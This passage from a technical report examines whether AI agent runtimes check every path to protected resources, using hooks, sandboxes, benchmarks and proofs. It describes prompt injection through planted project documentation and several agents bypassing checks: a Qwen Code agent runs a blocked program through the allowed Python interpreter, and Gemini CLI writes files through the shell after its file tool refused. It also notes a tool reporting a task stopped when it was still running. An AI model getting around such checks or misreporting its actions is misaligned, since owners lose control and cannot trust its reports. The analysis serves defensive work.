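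This is likely because an extension runs inside the browser, which reads and writes its data without calling the agent's runtime. An extension might insert text into a page before the agent reads it, and the runtime would record the website as the source, not the extension. An extension might also send a request from the owner's logged-in account after the agent has finished, and that request would not reach the outbound gate.

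Giving the agent a separate browser profile with no extensions and no personal logins removes much of this state. If the agent reuses that profile, cookies and site data can still carry information from one task to the next. A fresh profile for each task prevents that, but the agent then has to log in again whenever it needs an account.

### Changes between check and use

A resource can change after a gate checks it and before the agent uses it. Suppose the gate approves reading a file at some path, and another program replaces that file before the tool opens it. The hook ran and correctly approved the old file, but the agent reads the new one. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race. Son leaves it outside Governed MCP's scope, noting that the gap is closed when an agent does one thing at a time but open when several run concurrently.

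The same gap can appear without precise timing. Deno warns against letting a program write to a folder that contains another program it may start. The permission names the second program, so it still applies after the first program overwrites its file with different code.

Li and colleagues tested what happens when somebody edits a file between an agent's read and its write. In scripted runs of Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Claude Code, a shell command overwrote the newer edit in all three. The built-in file tools of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI also overwrote it, while Claude Code's rejected the write because the agent's copy was out of date. When a real model chose the actions, the newer edit survived in all 99 valid runs, because the model reread the file or only added to it. If a model did neither, an owner might delete a poisoned line from memory and the agent could write it back a moment later.

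Maloyan and Namiot close part of this gap by hashing an action in its final form, after the runtime has filled in its defaults. But the hash covers the contributing artifacts' identifiers and the call's arguments. If an argument is the path of a script, the script could change between the owner's approval and the run without changing the hash. To detect that change, the runtime would have to derive each identifier from the artifact's contents or include a fingerprint of the script in the hash.

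Besides the audit hooks, Dower's proposal for Python includes a more direct remedy, a hook for opening files that Python is about to execute. This hook can read the whole file into memory, check it and return those same bytes to Python, so replacing the file on disk afterwards doesn't affect that run. A memory hook can do the same by passing the model the exact text it has checked, instead of approving a path and letting another function read the file again.

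### What happens when a tag is missing

Maloyan and Namiot have a rule for content that escapes their hooks, which is that an artifact without a source tag counts as untrusted. The gate can apply this rule only to artifacts in the causal set, and the runtime must have noticed an artifact to put it there. For the health-check note, the possible outcomes are as follows:

| State of the runtime's record | Is the note in the causal set? | Decision if everything else is trusted |
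|---|---|---|
| Correct tag from the stranger's email | Yes | Deny unless the owner approves |
| Note recorded, but no tag | Yes | Deny; the text is unclear about approval |
| Note recorded with the owner's tag by mistake | Yes | Allow |
| No record that the note entered the context | No | Allow |

The rule therefore handles missing labels but not missing artifacts or wrong labels. The forged transcript records described earlier belong in the third row, because a runtime that assigned labels by message type would have marked them as the owner's text.

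Maloyan and Namiot also seem to describe missing tags inconsistently in two places. In the description of the hooks, content with no tag receives a provenance that includes every untrusted source. An action influenced by that content fails the trust condition, but the rule for allowing actions also accepts a valid approval from the owner, so on this reading the owner could still approve it.

The formal rule is stricter, because its wf condition applies even when the owner has approved the action. If the runtime tests the original, empty provenance record, untagged content fails this condition even with the owner's approval. If the runtime first replaces the empty record with the set of untrusted sources, the content passes and the owner can approve the action. The reference code specifically refuses empty provenance, which suggests that Maloyan and Namiot intend the strict version.

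Under the strict rule, one old file without a tag blocks every consequential action for the rest of the session. To continue, the owner would need a way to inspect the file and register it under her own tag, or she would have to start again without it. The lenient rule lets work continue, but the approval request can only list the source as unknown, and an owner who wants to finish a task may well approve the action anyway. The strict rule is safer for payments and changes to stored instructions, provided that the runtime offers a careful way to register old files.

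Neither version helps with the table's last row. A developer could address it by adding a check where the runtime sends the context to the model. The runtime would build the context only from registered artifacts and refuse to send any text without an identifier, so a note that bypassed the retrieval hook would cause an error. This works if the runtime has a single function that sends requests to the model, and if plugins cannot call the model another way. The check doesn't detect wrong tags, or variables that change an action without entering the context.

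### Why unseen effects need a sandbox

Better tag rules cannot stop an effect that bypasses the gate, because the gate never runs to apply them. Maloyan and Namiot therefore require an enclosing sandbox, and suggest a container, a small virtual machine or a limit on the system calls a process may make. Without a sandbox, they say, native code and direct system calls remain ways around the gate.

The soundness theorem does not remove this need, because it covers only actions that the gate lets through, and an email sent directly by a compiled library never reaches the gate. Even the mediation assumption covers only reads and writes of artifacts, so a library could satisfy it and still send a network message that contains no artifact.

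If the runtime and all its plugins share one sandbox container, a native plugin may still read the memory folder and use any credential in the container. The plugin can then reach much of what Alice wanted to protect, even though it cannot reach the rest of her laptop. Giving each plugin its own sandbox, with the runtime passing requests in and results out, protects her better.

That arrangement conflicts with Maloyan and Namiot's rule that the gate denies an action if a skill that influenced it ran in an unmonitored sandbox. A developer can resolve the conflict by starting the sandbox with only recorded inputs and closing its other connections. The runtime can then give the result the combined provenance of all the inputs, without needing to know which ones the skill read. For Alice's calendar plugin, the inputs might be her appointments, the current request and the plugin's own code. Anything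 the plugin fetches from the internet has to pass through a monitor that records the source before the content enters the sandbox.

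## How to tell whether mediation is complete

Alice cannot tell from ordinary use whether her runtime checks every access. A path that bypasses the hooks produces no refusal and no log entry, so a runtime with a gap looks the same as one without. Somebody has to search for such paths deliberately, and four kinds of evidence can help:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
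| Enumeration: listing the routes to protected resources and noting which have a check | Which listed routes lack a check | Routes missing from the list |
| Static analysis: examining the source code without running it | Whether any route through that code reaches an operation without passing a hook | Code outside the analysis |
| Scripted runs: issuing tool calls from a program in place of the model | Whether the runtime blocks a particular action | Actions that nobody scripted |
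| Proof: deriving a guarantee from stated assumptions | That the check enforces its policy on whatever reaches it | Whether the assumptions hold in the real runtime |

### Counting the paths in Governed MCP

Son published a list of 59 paths from agents and other programs to the services of Anima OS, which has the Governed MCP gateway in its kernel. A test program produced the list and recorded how each path is checked.

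| Type of path | Total | Pass through the gateway | Need no check, according to Son | Reach a resource unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions available to WebAssembly agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls from other programs | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| All paths | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

Of the ten paths that need no check, five only read metadata and five reach no governed resource. The six paths that need a check but lack one are the storage and messaging calls described earlier.

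The gateway checks 43 of 59 paths, or 72.9%. Excluding the ten paths that need no check, it covers 43 of 49, or 87.8%. The second figure is a fairer measure of the gateway, but neither amounts to complete mediation, because an attacker can use one of the six paths that need a check and don't get one.

The percentages also depend on what counts as a separate path. Agents reach all 20 MCP tools through one function, which is already among the 18 in the table's first row. If the tools are not also counted individually, 23 of 39 paths pass through the gateway (59.0%), or 23 of 29 (79.3%) without the ten exempt paths. If Anima OS added 100 more tools behind the same function, the original figure would rise from 72.9% to 89.9%, but the six gaps would remain.

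Which functions are exempt depends on the policy. Two of the exempt functions list the available tools or return details about one. Son exempts them because they change nothing. Maloyan and Namiot would require a hook on both, because either function can put a stranger's tool definition in front of the model.

The count is good evidence for a narrower claim. If the subjects are limited to WebAssembly agents and the operations to those with side effects, every listed path passes through the gateway. Son now limits the claim of complete mediation to the functions available to these agents and the MCP tools.

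The evidence for each path varies in strength. For each MCP tool, the test program asked the gateway for a verdict without running the tool. This shows that the gateway can judge such a call, but not that it judges every call before the tool runs. Son relies on the structure of the code to show the latter. Only the kernel's own code can use the function that runs tools directly, and agents can reach only a wrapper that calls the gateway first. The test program also confirmed that the gateway denied one dangerous call. All these results come from a single boot of the system.

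An earlier version of the paper claimed 123 paths, all mediated. Son withdrew that claim after rebuilding the test program. The new result is less impressive but more useful, because it lists the six calls that still need a check, while the earlier total gave readers nothing to verify.

The count covers only synchronous calls, in which the program waits for the result. Son lists several things that it does not prove:

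- The kernel may have flaws that let an attacker take control of it, and someone may tamper with the hardware.
- Programs may learn things from timing.
- When a WebAssembly program fails, control may return to the host. This currently has no side effects there, but a change in how WebAssembly handles exceptions would require another check.
- A program may ask for a function outside the list of 18. The compiler should refuse to load it, and the argument depends on that refusal.

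The argument also depends on the compiler that confines the agents. Son notes that researchers have found bugs in that compiler that broke this kind of confinement.

### How researchers checked the hooks in Linux

Linux developers faced the same problem in the early 2000s. Linux Security Modules is a framework of hooks in the Linux kernel that lets a separate security module allow or refuse operations. Its developers placed the hooks by hand throughout the kernel, often deep inside the code that handles files, processes and network connections. This gave each hook detailed information about the operation, but the developers could easily miss a route that needed a hook.

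Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, looked for missed routes with CQUAL, a tool that adds labels to the data types in a C program. Their method had four steps:

1. Label kernel objects, such as open files, as "unchecked" when the code first obtains them.
2. Change an object's label to "checked" once the code has passed it to a hook.
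3. Require the "checked" label in every function that performs a sensitive operation.
4. Report an error wherever an unchecked object could reach one of those functions.

This approach considers routes that are rarely taken in ordinary use, where Saltzer and Schroeder expected faults to go unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues found several potential vulnerabilities and showed that one was exploitable.

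The exploitable case involved locking a file. A Linux program refers to an open file by a number. The kernel looked up the file for that number and passed it to the hook, but a later function looked up the number again before locking the file. Between the two lookups, another thread of the program could make the number refer to a different file, so the kernel would lock a file that the hook had not approved. A log would not have revealed the fault, because the hook ran every time. The analysis found it because the second lookup produced a new object that no hook had checked.

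This kind of analysis depends on a correct list of sensitive operations, and people have to review its warnings because some are false alarms. It also showed only that some hook had checked an object, not that it was the right hook for the operation.

A developer could use the same method to enforce the rule that only registered text may enter the model's context. The analysis would then report a missing retrieval hook before release, instead of when a note reached the model. But it would not cover plugins the owner installs later, or a shell command that opens the file without using the runtime's functions.

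### What the tests of the ten-hook design establish

Maloyan and Namiot did not do this kind of analysis. Of their 42 tests, 13 check OpenClaw's source code. These checks are useful because a developer can tell from a failure that the design's reasoning may be out of date. But if a developer added a second function that saved memories without a hook, all 13 checks would still pass, because the lines the tests search for would not change.

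The three tests of the five connected hooks use stand-ins for two OpenClaw functions, which fill in a new job's defaults and validate its web address. Besides the health-check case, the tests confirm that the hooks correctly combine the sources of several memories. However, the test program calls the hooks itself, so the tests cannot show that OpenClaw would call them on every route.

Maloyan and Namiot's evidence supports the claim that the five hooks reach the right decision on one simulated path, and that the April version of OpenClaw contains the code where a developer would attach them. They go too far when they write that the source checks and the connected hooks together check the mediation assumption for these hooks, since they also acknowledge that the source checks do not prove complete mediation.

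### Replacing the model with a script

The result of a test with a real model depends both on whether the model attempts an action and on whether the runtime stops it. The scripted runs by Li and colleagues test only whether the runtime stops it.

A test with a real model can miss an open route if the model never tries it. In scripted runs of one network test, a shell command reached an internal host under all three coding agents. With a real model, the agent reached the host in five of five runs with Codex CLI, one of five with Gemini CLI and none with Claude Code, where the model never tried. Someone who had run only the real-model test might have concluded that Claude Code blocks the connection, but another model or a more persuasive attacker could use the open route.

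Real-model runs are still needed to find out whether a gap matters in practice. Gemini CLI's file tool blocks writes outside the project folder, even in bypass mode and even if the path is disguised. In all five real-model runs, the model wrote the file through the shell instead, without an attacker's help. In four of them, it did so after the file tool had blocked the write.

Li and colleagues also took two precautions that other testers could copy. They judged each result by inspecting the container's files and processes, because a tool's own report can be wrong, as when Claude Code reported stopping a task that was still running. They counted an action as blocked only after confirming that the agent had attempted it. Otherwise, a run that crashed early would have counted as a successful defence.

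A test can also break the check on purpose. Claude Code and Codex CLI can each use a model as a permission monitor. Li and colleagues replaced the monitor's answer with a malformed reply, an empty reply, a server error, a dropped connection or no reply for 100 seconds. In all five cases, both products retried for one to three minutes and then blocked the action, so they fail closed for these faults. Li and colleagues did not test whether text written by an attacker could cause a working monitor to approve a harmful action.

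Five runs of each real-model test leave considerable uncertainty. If all n runs give the same result, the lower end of the Wilson 95% interval for the true rate is

n / (n + z²), where z = 1.96.

For five runs, the lower bound is 5 / (5 + 3.84) ≈ 0.57, the 57% mentioned earlier. Li and colleagues therefore report that no exception occurred in five runs, not that the result always holds. Raising the lower bound to 95% would take 73 runs without an exception, and those runs would reduce the uncertainty only for the path they test.

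The experiments also give some idea of how far to trust documentation. Li and colleagues first judged their 116 operating-system mechanisms mainly from documents, source code and earlier research, then tested 25 of them. The results matched their analysis for 16, refined it for 7 and changed the verdict for 2. They had chosen to test mechanisms that documentation could not settle, so the remaining verdicts may need correction less often.

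### HarnessSecurity-Bench

A larger study, *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), compares agents with their security settings on and off. Three language models and two researchers first independently rated 40 coding agents on ten security mechanisms, such as file path restrictions and lists of permitted commands, using documentation and any available source code.

They confirmed that 205 of the mechanisms existed and 83 did not, but could not determine whether the other 112 did. Of the 205, 109 are off until the user enables them. They could not settle 53.1% of the ratings for closed-source products and 15.9% of those for open-source ones. An outsider often cannot tell whether a closed-source product has a given check, let alone whether the check is complete.

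Zhu and colleagues then tested nine of the mechanisms in Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot, all using the model GLM-5.2. They wrote or adapted 23 coding tasks and added malicious material to the surroundings of each one, such as project documentation that presents a harmful step as required. They ran ten trials for each combination of task, product and setting, for a total of 2,500.

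Separate programs checked whether the agent had met the task's requirements and whether the harmful effects had occurred. They examined changed files, database records and data received by the attacker's server, rather than the agent's own account of what it had done. The percentages below are of checks rather than trials, because one trial can include several checks.

| Setting | Products compared | Attack checks that succeeded, off → on | Task checks passed, off → on |
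|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 6 | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 6 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 4 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| MCP permissions | 6 | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Path restriction | 4 | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
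| Project trust | 5 | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Prompt-injection filter | 1 | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

Automatic approval is the only setting that removes a check when turned on. When it was off, a second model reviewed the agent's permission requests. The loss of completed work under project trust came entirely from Gemini CLI, which would not start in a folder marked as untrusted.

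The averages hide large differences between products. Path restriction reduced attack success from 100% to zero in Codex CLI and from 90% to zero in gptme. It changed attack success by only 2.5 percentage points in Qwen Code and not at all in Claude Code, where the rate was 97.5% with the setting on or off. A Claude Code user who relied on the average would expect the restriction to stop about half of these attacks. The differences may depend on where the check runs. Codex CLI's restriction is a sandbox setting, and Li and colleagues report that the kernel enforces its sandbox, so the restriction also covers shell commands. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

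One trial of Qwen Code shows how an agent can get around a check. The attacker's documentation described an unauthorised program as a required validation step. The gate rejected the program because it was not on the list of allowed commands. The agent then ran it through the Python interpreter, which was on the list, and all three harmful effects followed. In another trial, the agent completed the task without running the program, so the task did not require it.

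A successful attack with a setting turned on proves a gap if the setting was supposed to cover the harmful action. A failed attack proves much less, because the model may have ignored the bait. In the comparison for read-only mode, for example, only 8.3% of the attack checks succeeded even with the mode off. The study also used a single model and simulated services, so it is better evidence about which settings have gaps than about which have none.

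### Where a proof stops

A proof can cover everything an agent might propose, whereas tests can cover only the actions somebody thought of. The proof by David and colleagues takes the proposed events one at a time. At the start, the monitor has allowed nothing, so no rule is broken. For each new event, the monitor either refuses it, which leaves the record of allowed events unchanged, or allows it because the rules permit it given that record. The rules therefore hold after every step, even if an attacker controls the model.

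David and colleagues assume that every effect reaches the monitor. They also leave whoever deploys the system to ensure two things that the Lean proofs do not establish: that the runtime translates every relevant effect into a correct event, and that the event's description includes every disclosure the rules are meant to control.

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language with an enforcement core written in Lean. The program that checks each tool call includes the compiled core, so the functions that make the decision are the ones with proved properties.

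In one example, an agent may send the public part of a private report to Alice once. The core checks that the text came from the function that removes private fields, that the address came from a designated directory, and that the one permitted send has not been used. It counts the send as used before the mail tool runs, so a failed attempt also uses it up.

Most of the new proofs concern changes to such limited permissions, which can have surprising effects. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the core always uses the first permission on the list that fits. Someone then widens the first permission from B to "A or B". If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, so it can't finish a legitimate task. It can also now delete A a second time, which the original permissions did not allow.

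Shivakumar and colleagues tested Agenra on 51 policy changes that they wrote themselves. It certified all 21 that kept existing tasks working and none of the 30 that broke one. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending the report keeps every existing task working but also permits a second email.

The proofs cover only the core. Unproved Python code translates the policy, passes each call to the core and starts the tool after the core returns a decision. If a mistake in that code starts the mail tool without calling the core, the email is sent even though every proof is still valid. Shivakumar and colleagues also trust the Lean compiler and the developer's description of what each tool does. Agenra protects the policy from the agent by controlling access to objects inside the Python process, but Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that this does not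 isolate arbitrary Python code, which would include a plugin in the same process.

Finally, the proofs assume that calls run one at a time and that every relevant send and write passes through a point the policy covers. The second assumption is complete mediation itself. The proofs reduce the amount of code that a developer must examine in other ways, such as static analysis of the code that starts tools and scripted runs of the shell and the plugins.

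### What a checkable claim would have to list

Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers state, for each version of a product, which mechanisms exist, whether they are on by default and which operations they cover. They also want products to show users the settings actually in effect. A claim of complete mediation needs these details and several more:

- The subjects, the operations, the boundary and what the check must establish.
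- The product's version, settings and installed plugins, since changing any of them can open a new path.
- Every known path, including startup, recovery and background work, with an explanation of how the developer compiled the list.
- The check on each path, or the reason why the path needs none under the stated policy.
- The known unmediated paths, by name.
- What happens on each path when the check crashes, times out or returns an invalid answer.
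- The trusted components, such as the compiler, the sandbox and the code that starts tools.
- The evidence for each path, including how the tester confirmed that a blocked action was attempted.

Suppose the developer of Alice's runtime claims that nothing can change her memory file without a check on the source of the new text. Part of the list might look like this:

| Path to the memory file | Check | Evidence |
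|---|---|---|
| Memory tool | Memory-write hook | Static analysis finds no call to the saving function without the hook |
| Background review after a conversation | Memory-write hook | The same analysis, and a scripted run that triggers a review |
| Shell command | Sandbox that denies access to the folder | A scripted write fails and the file is unchanged |
| Plugin with native code | None | Known gap; the claim excludes installations with such plugins |

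Alice could then tell that the claim will no longer hold for her runtime once she installs the calendar plugin with its compiled library.
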